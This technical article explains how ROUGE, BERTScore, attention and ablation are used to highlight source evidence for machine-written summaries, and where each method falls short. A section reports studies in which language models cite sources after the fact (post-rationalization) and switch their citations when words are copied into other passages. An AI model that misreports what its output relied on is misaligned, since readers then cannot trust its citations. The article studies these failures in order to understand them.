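# Highlighting source evidence for generated text: ROUGE, BERTScore and cross-attention as explanation tools, and their limits

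## What a source highlight is and what it can claim

A source highlight marks part of an input text as evidence for a chosen piece of a machine's output. It is usually used in summarization, where a reader who wants to check a sentence of a machine-written summary clicks on it to highlight related sentences in the original article. *Summary Explorer* (Syed, Yousef and colleagues, 2021) presents a web tool that works this way. The tool holds the output of 55 summarization systems and can mark the two source sentences most closely related to each summary sentence.

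The reader can take those two sentences as a reason to believe the summary, or as the place the system got its statement from. These are different claims, and the mark on the screen looks the same for both. Take a short invented news item:

- (S1) "The council approved the new bridge on Monday."
- (S2) "The vote was seven to two."
- (S3) "Mayor Ortiz had opposed the plan."
- (S4) "Work will begin in May and cost $40 million."
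- (S5) "Opponents say the bridge will cost far more."

A system summarizes a source text as "The council backed a $40 million bridge." Another system might mistakenly write "rejected" instead of "backed".

### How machines write from a source

Extractive summarization copies sentences or shorter spans from the document, while abstractive summarization writes new sentences word by word. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) uses this division to sort the field. An extractive summary of the bridge item might repeat S1, and anyone could find the original by searching for it. The summary above is abstractive. It uses the word "backed", which isn't in the article, and joins the decision in S1 to the price in S4. *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (Suhara and Alikaniotis, 2024) starts from the problem that nobody can see directly which input sentences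 the information in an abstractive summary came from.

In data-to-text generation, a system writes a description from a table or a list of fields, such as "decision: approved" and "cost: $40 million", and a highlight marks a cell or a field. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) groups this task with summarization because both, unlike story generation, require the text to stay true to a source.

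Language models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text such as words or parts of words. The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Older methods gave each word one fixed embedding, but current models update the numbers as the sentence passes through their layers. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of "bank", which ends up with different embeddings when it means the side of a river and when it means a place that takes deposits.

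An encoder-decoder model processes the input with an encoder and generates the output with a decoder, which uses a separate module called cross-attention to draw on the encoded input. A decoder-only model treats input and output as one sequence and uses a single self-attention module. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, describe the decoder-only design as now dominant, with T5 and BART among the well-known encoder-decoder models. Most recent language models therefore have no cross-attention weights to use for highlighting, so a method based on them would have to use the self-attention from output tokens back to input tokens instead.

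### A score, then a cut

A highlighting method first computes a score R(s, Y) for every source unit s, given the output Y. A unit can be a token, a sentence, a table cell or a data field. The method then keeps either every unit whose score exceeds a threshold d or the k units with the highest scores. Suhara and Alikaniotis write the threshold version for a document D as D′ = {s ∈ D : R(s) > d}.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general definition with the same structure. An "evaluator" v(z, s) assigns a number to a stretch of output z and a source s, and the pair counts as an attribution when that number is at least a threshold α. Including z lets a reader check only "$40 million", for which the best evidence is in a different sentence from the best evidence for "backed".

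The selection rule affects what a highlight can show. Suppose a method scores the sentences of the bridge article at 0.8 for S1, 0.6 for S4, 0.5 for S5, 0.2 for S3 and 0.1 for S2. A threshold of 0.55 and a top-two rule both select S1 and S4. A top-three rule adds S5, in which opponents dispute the price. Now suppose the summary also contained the sentence "The council closed the library." A threshold could leave the article unmarked, which would be a useful warning, but a top-two rule would still mark two sentences. A fixed number of highlights also suits some texts better than others. Suhara and Alikaniotis had annotators mark the source sentences behind summaries from the PEGASUS model. The annotators marked an average of 1.72 source sentences per summary sentence on CNN/DailyMail news and 3.09 on XSum, whose summaries reword the article much more.

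Scoring units one at a time also misses how they work together. S4 gives a price without naming the bridge, so only S1 and S4 together justify "a $40 million bridge". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines the most common kind of highlight as a list with one importance score per input token, and points out that such a list cannot capture tokens that matter jointly. Some methods therefore score pairs or groups of tokens. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the linearity assumption behind ordinary heat maps, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. The paper does not endorse this assumption, and it looks wrong for the bridge summary.

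### What each score needs

ROUGE and BERTScore need only the source and the summary. ROUGE counts the words or word sequences they share, and BERTScore matches tokens whose contextual embeddings are similar. The embeddings come from a neural network, which can be unrelated to the model that wrote the summary.

Attention scores need access to the inside of the summarizer, since they use the weights it computed while writing. Ablation needs further runs of the model: someone deletes S4, say, and measures how probable the same summary is without it. Suhara and Alikaniotis use an ablation score that they call perplexity gain. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and the score for a sentence s is

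PPL(Y | X without s; θ) − PPL(Y | X; θ),

where X is the full input and θ the model. A large positive value means that the model finds its summary much less expected once s is gone.

The similarity score sim(s, Y) depends only on s and Y, not on θ or the rest of X, so it is the same whoever wrote the summary. If PEGASUS and a newspaper editor both wrote "The council backed a $40 million bridge", ROUGE would mark the same sentences for both. In *SummVis*, Vig, Kryściński and colleagues (2021) use this property to draw the same kinds of marks on generated summaries and human-written reference summaries. They contrast this "model-agnostic" comparison with earlier tools that relied on a particular model's attention.

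This independence is convenient for comparing texts but a serious problem for explaining a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a criterion from earlier work on explanation methods, that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same when researchers randomize the model's weights. ROUGE and BERTScore automatically fail this test when the article and summary are held fixed. Their highlights may still coincide with the sentences a model relied on, perhaps often, but establishing that requires examining the model.

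Suhara and Alikaniotis also compute perplexity gain, an ablation score, for human-written summaries. They measure how well PEGASUS predicts the human's words with and without each source sentence. The scores show which sentences help PEGASUS predict the summary, but they can't show which sentences the human writer had in mind.

### Support and influence

Support is a relation between texts. A source unit supports a statement if it gives good reason to accept it. Worledge and colleagues call this corroborative attribution and list three common tests for it. The source may contain the statement word for word, contain something the statement validly paraphrases, or logically entail the statement. "The council backed the bridge" fails the word-for-word test against S1 but passes the other two. Worledge and colleagues also observe that the same sources would support the output if another model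 had produced it. We can therefore use a method that looks only at the texts to make claims about support, though similar wording is a crude test of it. For example, S5 shares the word "bridge" with the summary and discusses the bridge's cost, but it casts doubt on the price.

Influence is a causal relation. A source unit influences a statement if removing or changing the unit would change the model's probability of producing that statement. The corresponding term in Worledge and colleagues is contributive attribution, which they define for training data by comparing a model with a counterfactual one trained without a given document. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to text in the prompt, where the comparison takes far less computation because no model has to be retrained. It uses the probability of a chosen phrase given the input and the response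 so far. In the bridge example, this means comparing the probability that "backed" follows "The council" when S1 is in the article with the probability when S1 is removed.

A source passage can influence a statement without supporting it. Nothing in the article supports "The council rejected a $40 million bridge", but S3, which mentions the mayor's opposition, might have led the model to write "rejected". If deleting S3 makes that word much less probable, S3 influenced the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a misread fact to show why someone might want this information. A search for support may return nothing, while a method that measures influence can point to the passage the model misread. However, an unlabelled influence highlight is risky because a hurried reader could take "Mayor Ortiz had opposed the plan" as confirmation that the council rejected the bridge.

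A source can also support a statement without having influenced it, which is harder to notice. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document containing the answer. The model may have already learned the answer in training, write "Berlin", and then cite the document because it matches, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The citation is correct, and the output is the same as if the model had taken the answer from the document. Something similar could happen in the bridge example. If S1 were deleted, a recorded vote and a start date for the work might be enough for the model to write "backed" anyway. S1 could therefore be the best evidence in the article and still have little measured influence.

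Asking the model to name its own source does not solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five numbered passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from the web, even though the passage first cited was still there. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker, but after the change it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode.

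### Two meanings of "faithful"

Summarization research and explanation research use the word "faithfulness" differently. In summarization, it means agreement with the source. Maynez and colleagues count any span that the document does not support as a hallucination, and call it intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere. Saying that the council "rejected" the bridge would be an intrinsic hallucination. "The council backed a $40 million bridge over the Severn" would contain an extrinsic one, even if the bridge does cross the Severn, because the summary is judged only against the article. Likewise, the original summary would still agree with S4 if the bridge ended up costing $60 million.

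Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, use the word in this sense and state the strict version of the rule, that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. They doubt that human annotators apply it. They had five language models judge individual sentences and compared those judgments with people's verdicts on whole summaries in four benchmarks. The human verdicts tracked the average of the sentence judgments more closely than they tracked the strict rule for all five models on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. People seem willing to pass a mostly sound summary with a bad sentence, which is a decent argument for tools that make them check one sentence at a time.

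In research on explanation, faithfulness means how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg define it this way, and Sun still does in 2026. Work on citations uses the term less consistently. Wallat and colleagues note that some researchers say "answer faithfulness" when they mean that the cited document supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affects it.

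Factual consistency is the agreement of a generated text with its source. Explanation faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the output depended on. Either can occur without the other. For example, a highlight on S3 might be a faithful explanation of the word "rejected" even though that word is inconsistent with the source, while a highlight on S1 might be an unfaithful explanation of "backed", which is consistent.

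Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful to the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure it by how closely a model's highlights resemble those drawn by human annotators. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights would reflect what the model had relied on. This objection is much weaker for a highlight meant only to show that the source supports the generated text, because people can read both and judge whether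 it does.

One way to test a claim of influence is to build cases where the answer's origin is known. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave models passages that contradicted their training, such as one that placed the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have taken it from the passage, so an accurate highlight should fall on that passage. They tested ablation, a gradient-based method, attention weights, and their own method, which uses selected attention heads. Their method did best, but all four were less accurate on longer passages. When the input held two passages, ablation and the gradient-based method tended to favor the later one, while the two attention-based methods tended to favor the earlier one.

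## Text-similarity scores: ROUGE and BERTScore

ROUGE and BERTScore measure how similar two texts are. Researchers designed both to grade a machine's output by comparing it with a text that a person wrote for the same input, and they take a high score as a sign of good output. Lin (2004) introduced ROUGE to compare machine summaries with ideal summaries written by people. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced BERTScore and tested it on translations and image captions.

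Highlighting tools use the same formulas to compare a summary sentence with each sentence of the source article. These texts differ more than the ones compared in grading, where a machine summary and a human reference summary cover roughly the same content at roughly the same length. A source sentence often contains only part of what the summary sentence reports, along with details that the summary leaves out.

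### Counting shared words with ROUGE

The simplest score in the ROUGE family, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Let m be the number of words that two texts share, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both. With the summary sentence as the text under test and the source sentence as the reference, precision P, recall R and F1 are

P = m / (number of words in the summary sentence)

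R = m / (number of words in the source sentence)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the source sentence, and recall is the share of the source sentence's words that also occur in the summary. F1 is high only when both are high. It equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two sentences, so it is the same whichever sentence is the reference.

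The example summary, "The council backed a $40 million bridge", has seven words if we ignore capital letters and punctuation, count "$40" as one word, and keep stopwords (very common words such as "the"). S1, "The council approved the new bridge on Monday", has eight words and shares "the", "council" and "bridge" with the summary. Precision is 3/7, recall is 3/8, and F1 is 6/15, or 0.40. S4, which gives the start date and the price, has nine words and shares "$40" and "million", so its F1 is 4/16, or 0.25. S5, in which opponents predict a higher cost, has eight words and shares "the" and "bridge", so its F1 is 4/15, or 0.27.

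ROUGE-1 therefore ranks S5 above S4, the only sentence that contains the price. A tool that marked the two best matches would mark S1 and S5, neither of which mentions $40 million. S4 and S5 each share two words with the summary, and S5 scores higher only because it is one word shorter. If the software splits "$40" into a dollar sign and a number, S4 gains a match and rises to 0.33, while S5 falls to 0.25. Dropping "the" and "a" from all the texts also reverses the order, with 0.29 for S4 and 0.17 for S5.

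ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of neighboring words. The summary has six such pairs. S1 contains one of them ("the council") and S4 contains another ("$40 million"). S5 contains none, because "the" and "bridge" are adjacent in S5 but not in the summary. ROUGE-L replaces m with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For S1 that series is "the, council, bridge". In every sentence of this article, the shared words appear in the same order as in the summary, so ROUGE-L gives the same values as ROUGE-1.

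A tool can average the three F1 scores, which rewards a source sentence for sharing phrases as well as words:

| Source sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (approval) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| S2 (vote count) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| S3 (mayor's opposition) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| S4 (start date and price) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| S5 (opponents on cost) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

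By average score, S4 is back in second place, though only by 0.03. S2 and S3 score 0.10 from the word "the" alone, so a threshold must be well above zero to exclude them.

The false summary, "The council rejected a $40 million bridge", gets the same ROUGE scores as the version with "backed". The article contains neither "backed" nor "rejected", so each counts as one unmatched word, and ROUGE can't distinguish a synonym of "approved" from its opposite.

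Exact matches can mislead too. Suppose the article also contained the background sentence "In 2019 the council backed a $30 million bridge." It shares six words with the true summary and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.75, nearly twice the score of S1, even though it describes a different vote and a different price.

### Comparing embeddings with BERTScore

BERTScore replaces the yes-or-no match between words with a degree of similarity. A pretrained neural network, called the encoder, produces a contextual embedding for every token in each text. The original encoder was BERT, a language model from 2018. For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend a later relative, the 24-layer RoBERTa-large, and take the embeddings from the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations.

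The next step compares every token x of the source sentence with every token y of the summary sentence by cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The results form a matrix with one row for each summary token and one column for each source token. Here is an example with invented numbers for two shortened phrases, "council backed bridge" from the summary and "council approved new bridge" from S1.

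| | council | approved | new | bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| council | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| backed | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| bridge | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Even "council" and "council" fall short of 1, because their neighbors differ.

Each token then takes its best match in the other text. This matching is greedy: several tokens may choose the same partner, and nothing forces a one-to-one pairing. Precision averages the best value in each row, and recall averages the best value in each column:

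P = (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.90

R = (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.50 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.80

F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.80 / (0.90 + 0.80) = 0.85.

ROUGE-1 gives the same two phrases 0.57 because only "council" and "bridge" match. The two scores differ mostly because BERTScore also pairs "backed" with "approved".

An optional step gives rare tokens more weight than common ones. The weight is the inverse document frequency, or idf:

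idf(w) = −log(share of the reference sentences that contain w).

A token that occurs in every sentence gets a weight of 0, and one that occurs in one sentence out of a hundred gets 4.6 with natural logarithms. If "council", "approved", "new" and "bridge" had weights of 2, 3, 1 and 3, recall in the example would rise from 0.80 to 0.85, because the poorly matched "new" would count for less. This weighting would also reduce the credit S5 gets for "the". Zhang and colleagues found that it clearly helped with image captions but only sometimes with translations. A highlighting tool also has to choose which sentences to calculate the weights from. Within a single article about a bridge, "bridge" is common and would get a low weight.

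The last step makes the numbers easier to read. Cosine similarities could in principle run from −1 to 1, but BERTScore values crowd into a much narrower range. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured a baseline b for each language and encoder by averaging the score over a million pairs of sentences drawn at random from the web. They then rescale a raw score s as

(s − b) / (1 − b).

Rescaling with an invented baseline of 0.70 changes the F1 of 0.85 to 0.49. Rescaling keeps the ranking, so it doesn't affect a tool that marks the two best sentences. A tool with a fixed threshold has to adjust it, because a cutoff of 0.80 would mark this match before rescaling but not after.

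Precision, recall and F1 can also rank different sentences highest. A long source passage contains more tokens that could closely match each summary token, so a score based only on how well the summary's tokens are matched will tend to be higher for long passages. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, found the same effect in grading when they submitted an entire news article as its own summary and compared it with human summaries. Recall, which here measures how well the tokens of the human summaries are matched in the submitted text, rose from 0.266 for a proper summary to 0.332. Precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177 on the rescaled scale, and F1 from 0.223 to 0.065.

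F1 avoids that problem but penalizes a source sentence for everything the summary left out. S4 scores lower because it also gives the start date, even though this doesn't make it weaker evidence for the price.

### What embeddings gain on paraphrase

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of word matching with the sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU, a word-overlap score for translation, rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although the second is closer in meaning. ROUGE-1 also ranks the travel sentence higher, with an F1 of 0.44 against 0.25. A similarity matrix can pair "consumers" with "people" and "imported" with "foreign".

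This flexibility brought BERTScore closer to human judgment than BLEU. In a 2018 evaluation of German-to-English translations, BERTScore's rank agreement with human ratings of individual sentences was 0.550 and BLEU's was 0.415, where 1 is full agreement. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, found a wider gap on a small German-English test set built around difficulties such as ambiguous words and verb tense. Each item had two correct translations and at least one wrong one. BERTScore scored the second correct translation as more similar to the first than any wrong translation was in 75.5% of cases, and BLEU did so in 36.2%.

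Embeddings also handle word order better than ROUGE. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 gives the pair the maximum score of 1. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on 667 pairs of this kind, some true paraphrases and some with words swapped so that the meaning changed. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase. Guessing gives 0.5. ROUGE-L reached 0.54 and BERTScore about 0.69. On ordinary question pairs without deliberate swaps, they scored similarly, with 0.74 for ROUGE-L and 0.76 for BERTScore.

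An AUC of 0.69 still means many rankings are wrong, and a classifier trained on such swaps reached 0.83. BERTScore uses a pretrained encoder without further training on which differences matter.

### Opposites, names and numbers

Embeddings reflect context, which helps match "backed" with "approved". But "approved" and "rejected" also occur in similar contexts, since councils approve and reject the same kinds of plans and budgets. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) attribute encoders' trouble with negation to this dependence on context. Mayors' names and sums of money pose the same problem, since one name or sum can usually replace another without making the sentence odd.

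If "rejected" replaces "backed" in the invented matrix, and its similarity to "approved" is 0.80 instead of 0.85, F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.83. A real encoder would also change the embeddings of the neighboring words, so the drop could be larger, but the formula has no term that penalizes a reversal of meaning more than a slight change of style.

A basic test of a similarity score is whether it falls when a correct text becomes wrong. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) provides 31,000 examples for this test. Each contains an English translation of a sentence from one of ten languages, a copy with one error inserted, and a human translation against which both are scored. There are 35 kinds of change, and those rated critical include opposites, negations, wrong names and wrong numbers. BERTScore gave the damaged version a lower score in 98.1% of critical cases, compared with 76.9%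 for ROUGE-2. Ties counted as failures, which probably hurt ROUGE-2 considerably, because replacing "backed" with "rejected", for example, cannot reduce the overlap if "backed" had no match in the human translation.

The falls in BERTScore were often tiny, however, and their size had little to do with how serious the error was. Karpinska and colleagues divided each fall by the fall for an empty translation. The result was 0.044 for a wrong number, 0.067 for a pronoun of the wrong gender, and 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case, which leaves its meaning intact.

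He et al. got a similarly mixed result for summaries. They damaged human-written news summaries by increasing amounts and checked whether each score kept falling. BERTScore passed the tests in which they negated sentences or switched names around. It failed when they cut off the ends of summaries, because precision rose as the text got shorter and offset the loss of recall. They also ran an automatic search for harmful edits that BERTScore would miss. In one translated sentence, changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%. When they turned such edits into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, BERTScore did not consistently miss the errors, which suggests that it overlooks changed numbers in some sentences but not in all.

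*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) describes a more recent test, in which a language model replaced specific words to put a factual error into every sentence of summaries of long narratives. ROUGE-L and BERTScore F1 both fell only slightly. Small edits suited the test because rewriting whole sentences would have lowered both scores regardless of factual accuracy.

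Each of these tests changes only one thing in a sentence. A highlighting tool has to rank sentences that differ in many ways at once, so a small penalty for a wrong number can be outweighed by other differences in wording. A second experiment by Hanna and Bojar comes much closer to that situation. For each German sentence, they had a faulty machine translation, a human editor's correction of it, and an independent human translation.

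They first used the independent translation as the reference. BERTScore rated the corrected version above the faulty one in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of error. They then used the corrected version as the reference and compared the faulty translation, which shared most of the reference's wording, with the independent translation, which was correct but phrased differently. BERTScore rated the independent translation higher in only 44% to 73% of cases, and in 46% where the error was a wrong choice of word. Guessing would give 50%. BLEU rated the independent translation higher in less than 13% of cases for every type of error. Some types had few examples, and one had only 14, but BERTScore's accuracy dropped for all seven.

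The scores also make it hard to set a fixed threshold. Pairs of correct translations in this experiment had an average BERTScore of 0.587. In a separate set of English essays, sentences that still contained five errors averaged 0.812 against their fully corrected versions. A cutoff of 0.70 would therefore reject the average correct paraphrase and accept the average faulty sentence. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ. Hanna and Bojar attribute the gap to style, since the essay sentences were edits of one original and the translations came from different writers.

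*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separates the effect of wording from the effect of meaning. Frias paired each of 20 short statements with four variants, two with the same decision and two with the opposite one. In each case, one variant stayed close to the original wording and the other moved far from it. Frias then scored all 80 pairs with nine encoder set-ups. The study uses sentence embeddings, which represent a whole text as one list of numbers, so it is relevant to encoders in general rather than to BERTScore's token matching.

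People usually change only a word or two to reverse an instruction, but nearly every word to rephrase it. When Frias compared close-worded reversals with freely worded agreements, every reversal received a higher similarity score than every agreement in 13 of 18 combinations of set-up and task. The AUC for picking out the agreements was therefore 0 in those combinations, and it was never above 0.04 in the others. When the amount of shared wording was held constant, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two best set-ups reached 0.79 to 0.90 when separating outright reversals from paraphrases with equally close wording.

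Good encoders do therefore register a reversal, but differences in wording usually have a larger effect. The exact figures are less reliable than the contrast between the two comparisons, because the set of examples is small, one model generated it, and one annotator labeled it. The contrast matters for highlighting because nobody controls for wording in a news article. A quotation from an opponent may repeat the summary's phrasing almost exactly, while the sentence that supports the summary uses different words.

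Embedding models can score a phrase and its negation as very similar. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compares three embedding models on medical phrases. They gave "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. The model that scored this pair 0.96 gave "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer" only 0.92, so changing the notation lowered the score more than negating the finding did. The models varied a lot, though, and one scored "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" at only 0.56.

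Numbers look even harder. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The embedding of the right answer, such as a 20% stake, should be closer to the question's than the embedding of the wrong one, such as a 5% stake. The models chose correctly 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and older encoders averaged 51%. RoBERTa, the model family that BERTScore uses for English, scored 50.8% on the main set of 1,000 questions.

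This task is harder than highlighting. A model has to treat 20 as greater than 15, whereas matching "$40 million" in a summary to "$40 million" in S4 only requires recognizing the same number. The poor results still suggest that embeddings are unreliable for matching amounts when the source gives an amount in another form or contains several amounts. Word matching works better when the figures are identical, which is a reason to keep ROUGE alongside BERTScore.

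### Attempts at repair

Researchers can train an encoder to separate sentences with opposite meanings. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, assembled 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases, and retrained a sentence encoder on them. They measured the effect on the DEMETR errors, again calculating each penalty as a fraction of the score drop for an empty text. The penalty rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for a negation and from 0.07 to 0.24 for an opposite word.

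The improvement on "not" carried over poorly to other errors. The penalty for a wrong number rose from 0.01 to 0.02, while the penalty for a wrong name fell from 0.12 to 0.04. The encoder also got worse at retrieval (finding relevant texts), and its average score fell from 43.1 to 36.1. Highlighting tools do something similar to retrieval, so an encoder that handles "not" better could still choose worse source sentences.

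Truong and colleagues later trained encoders on synthetic examples of negation and hedging generated by a large language model. They report much better results on negation tests and about the same as before on general ones. This is a better trade-off, but the training addresses negation and hedging rather than names or amounts.

Changing the cutoff or the formula seems less promising. Frias combined similarity with the amount of shared wording, so that a high score would count for less when two texts used the same words. This reached 75% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) on the data Frias fitted it to. It reached 53% on separately written texts, because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two collections. An entailment checker, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, did no better on the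 separately written texts.

### Why tools use them anyway

Both scores take little compute. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues computed BERTScore for 192.5 sentence pairs per second on a single consumer graphics card. At that rate, comparing every sentence of a 30-sentence article with every sentence of a three-sentence summary would take about half a second for the 90 pairs. ROUGE doesn't need a neural network. By comparison, ablating each article sentence in turn would take 30 more runs of the summarizer.

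Because both scores use only the two texts, a newspaper can compute them for a summary from a commercial model whose weights and attention are secret, and a reader who doubts a highlight can recompute it. The reader and the newspaper must use the same settings, though. For ROUGE, they must agree on how to split "$40" and on whether both occurrences of "the" in S1 count as matches. For BERTScore, they need the same encoder, layer, idf weights and baseline. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve encoders and found no configuration clearly best everywhere.

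The reasons for a match are also easy to inspect, especially with ROUGE. Karpinska and colleagues point out that anyone can trace a word-overlap score to the presence or absence of particular words. If a tool shows that it chose S5 for "the" and "bridge", the reader can quickly dismiss the match. With BERTScore, a tool can draw a line from "backed" to "approved" to show that the score paired them, but the reader cannot tell from the embeddings why the pair scored 0.85 rather than 0.60.

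Insensitivity to opposites can be useful for highlighting. A reader checking "The council rejected a $40 million bridge" needs to see S1, where the council approves it. ROUGE and BERTScore both give S1 a high score because it is about the same council and bridge, so the reader can spot the contradiction. If contradictory sentences scored zero, the highlight would hide the one passage that exposes the error. It is more damaging for highlighting when S5 pushes S4 off the list, because the reader then never sees the price.

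The argument depends on somebody reading both sentences. Frias audited production software that compared rewritten instructions with the originals by embedding similarity and flagged any that scored below 0.60. The software caught none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and scored 0.96.

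## Summary-exploration tools: SummVis and Summary Explorer

SummVis and Summary Explorer, both from 2021, use similarity scores to highlight text so that people can read a summary alongside its source. SummVis highlights words and phrases, and the user decides how similar two words must be before the tool links them. Summary Explorer highlights whole source sentences, always two for each summary sentence. Both tools are meant mainly for people who study summarization systems, and most of their examples come from news.

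### How SummVis marks a summary

SummVis, a tool by Vig and colleagues, shows the source document on the left and one or more summaries on the right. It compares the texts lexically, by finding shared n-grams (runs of neighboring words), and semantically, by computing the cosine similarity between word embeddings. The user can choose fixed embeddings from spaCy, a language-processing library, or contextual ones from layer 17 of RoBERTa-large, also the default in BERTScore.

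| Mark | Meaning | In "The council backed a $40 million bridge" |
|---|---|---|
| Colored underline | The words also occur in the source | "council", "$40 million", "bridge" |
| Bold | The word does not occur in the source | "backed" |
| Bold and red | A name or other entity does not occur in the source | None |
| Dotted underline | The word's best match in the source exceeds the similarity threshold | "backed", if "approved" is similar enough |
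| Gray | A stopword, which the matching ignores | "the", "a" |

SummVis gives each summary sentence its own underline color, so a reader can see which parts of the document it overlaps with. Pointing at a word shows its closest matches and the highest similarity score, and clicking it scrolls the document to the match. Vig and colleagues say the similarity scores may be unreliable, and they provide these details so users can judge the matches for themselves.

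The red marks are useful for catching invented names. If the summary placed the bridge "over the Severn", "Severn" would appear in red because the article never mentions it. The marks are less useful for catching "rejected", which would appear in bold just as "backed" does. In the earlier invented example, "backed" had a similarity of 0.85 to "approved", and "rejected" had 0.80. A threshold of 0.75 would give both words a dotted underline, and 0.90 would give neither one. A threshold of 0.82 would underline only "backed", but a user would have to know the right answer to choose it, and other pairs of words would need other thresholds.

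### Four kinds of summary, two kinds of similarity

Vig and colleagues combine the two comparisons in a grid:

| | High semantic similarity | Low semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| High lexical similarity | Extraction: the summary quotes the document | Misinterpretation: the summary uses the document's words but misreads them |
| Low lexical similarity | Abstraction: the summary rephrases the document | Hallucination: the summary adds information that the document lacks |

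The grid has no numerical cutoffs, so readers look at the marks and judge where a passage belongs. The two cells on the left describe wording, which similarity scores measure fairly well. The two on the right describe errors, and a low similarity score is weak evidence of an error.

Vig and colleagues illustrate misinterpretation with homonyms, words that look the same but have different meanings. Contextual embeddings may reveal a summary that confuses two senses of "bank", but fixed embeddings cannot, because they always give the two uses a similarity of 1. Most misreadings don't involve homonyms. "Mayor Ortiz approved the new bridge" would look like extraction, because it takes every word from the bridge article and uses each in its original sense, but it reverses the mayor's position.

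The hallucination cell can include supported statements and miss invented ones. "Nine members took part in the vote" follows from S2, which gives the result as seven to two, but it shares only "the" and "vote" with that sentence and could score low on both measures. "The council approved the new library" is invented but would score high on both. The grid can help a reader decide which passages to check first, but it can't identify the last two categories.

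### "Man", "David" and "Timothy"

Vig and colleagues found a similar weakness in a case study of one CNN/DailyMail article and its summaries from four models. Summaries from three of the models named people who do not appear in the article. One version of PEGASUS copied several sentences from the article and inserted the name "David Wheeler". The human-written reference summary also contained a name missing from the article, "Timothy Winslow".

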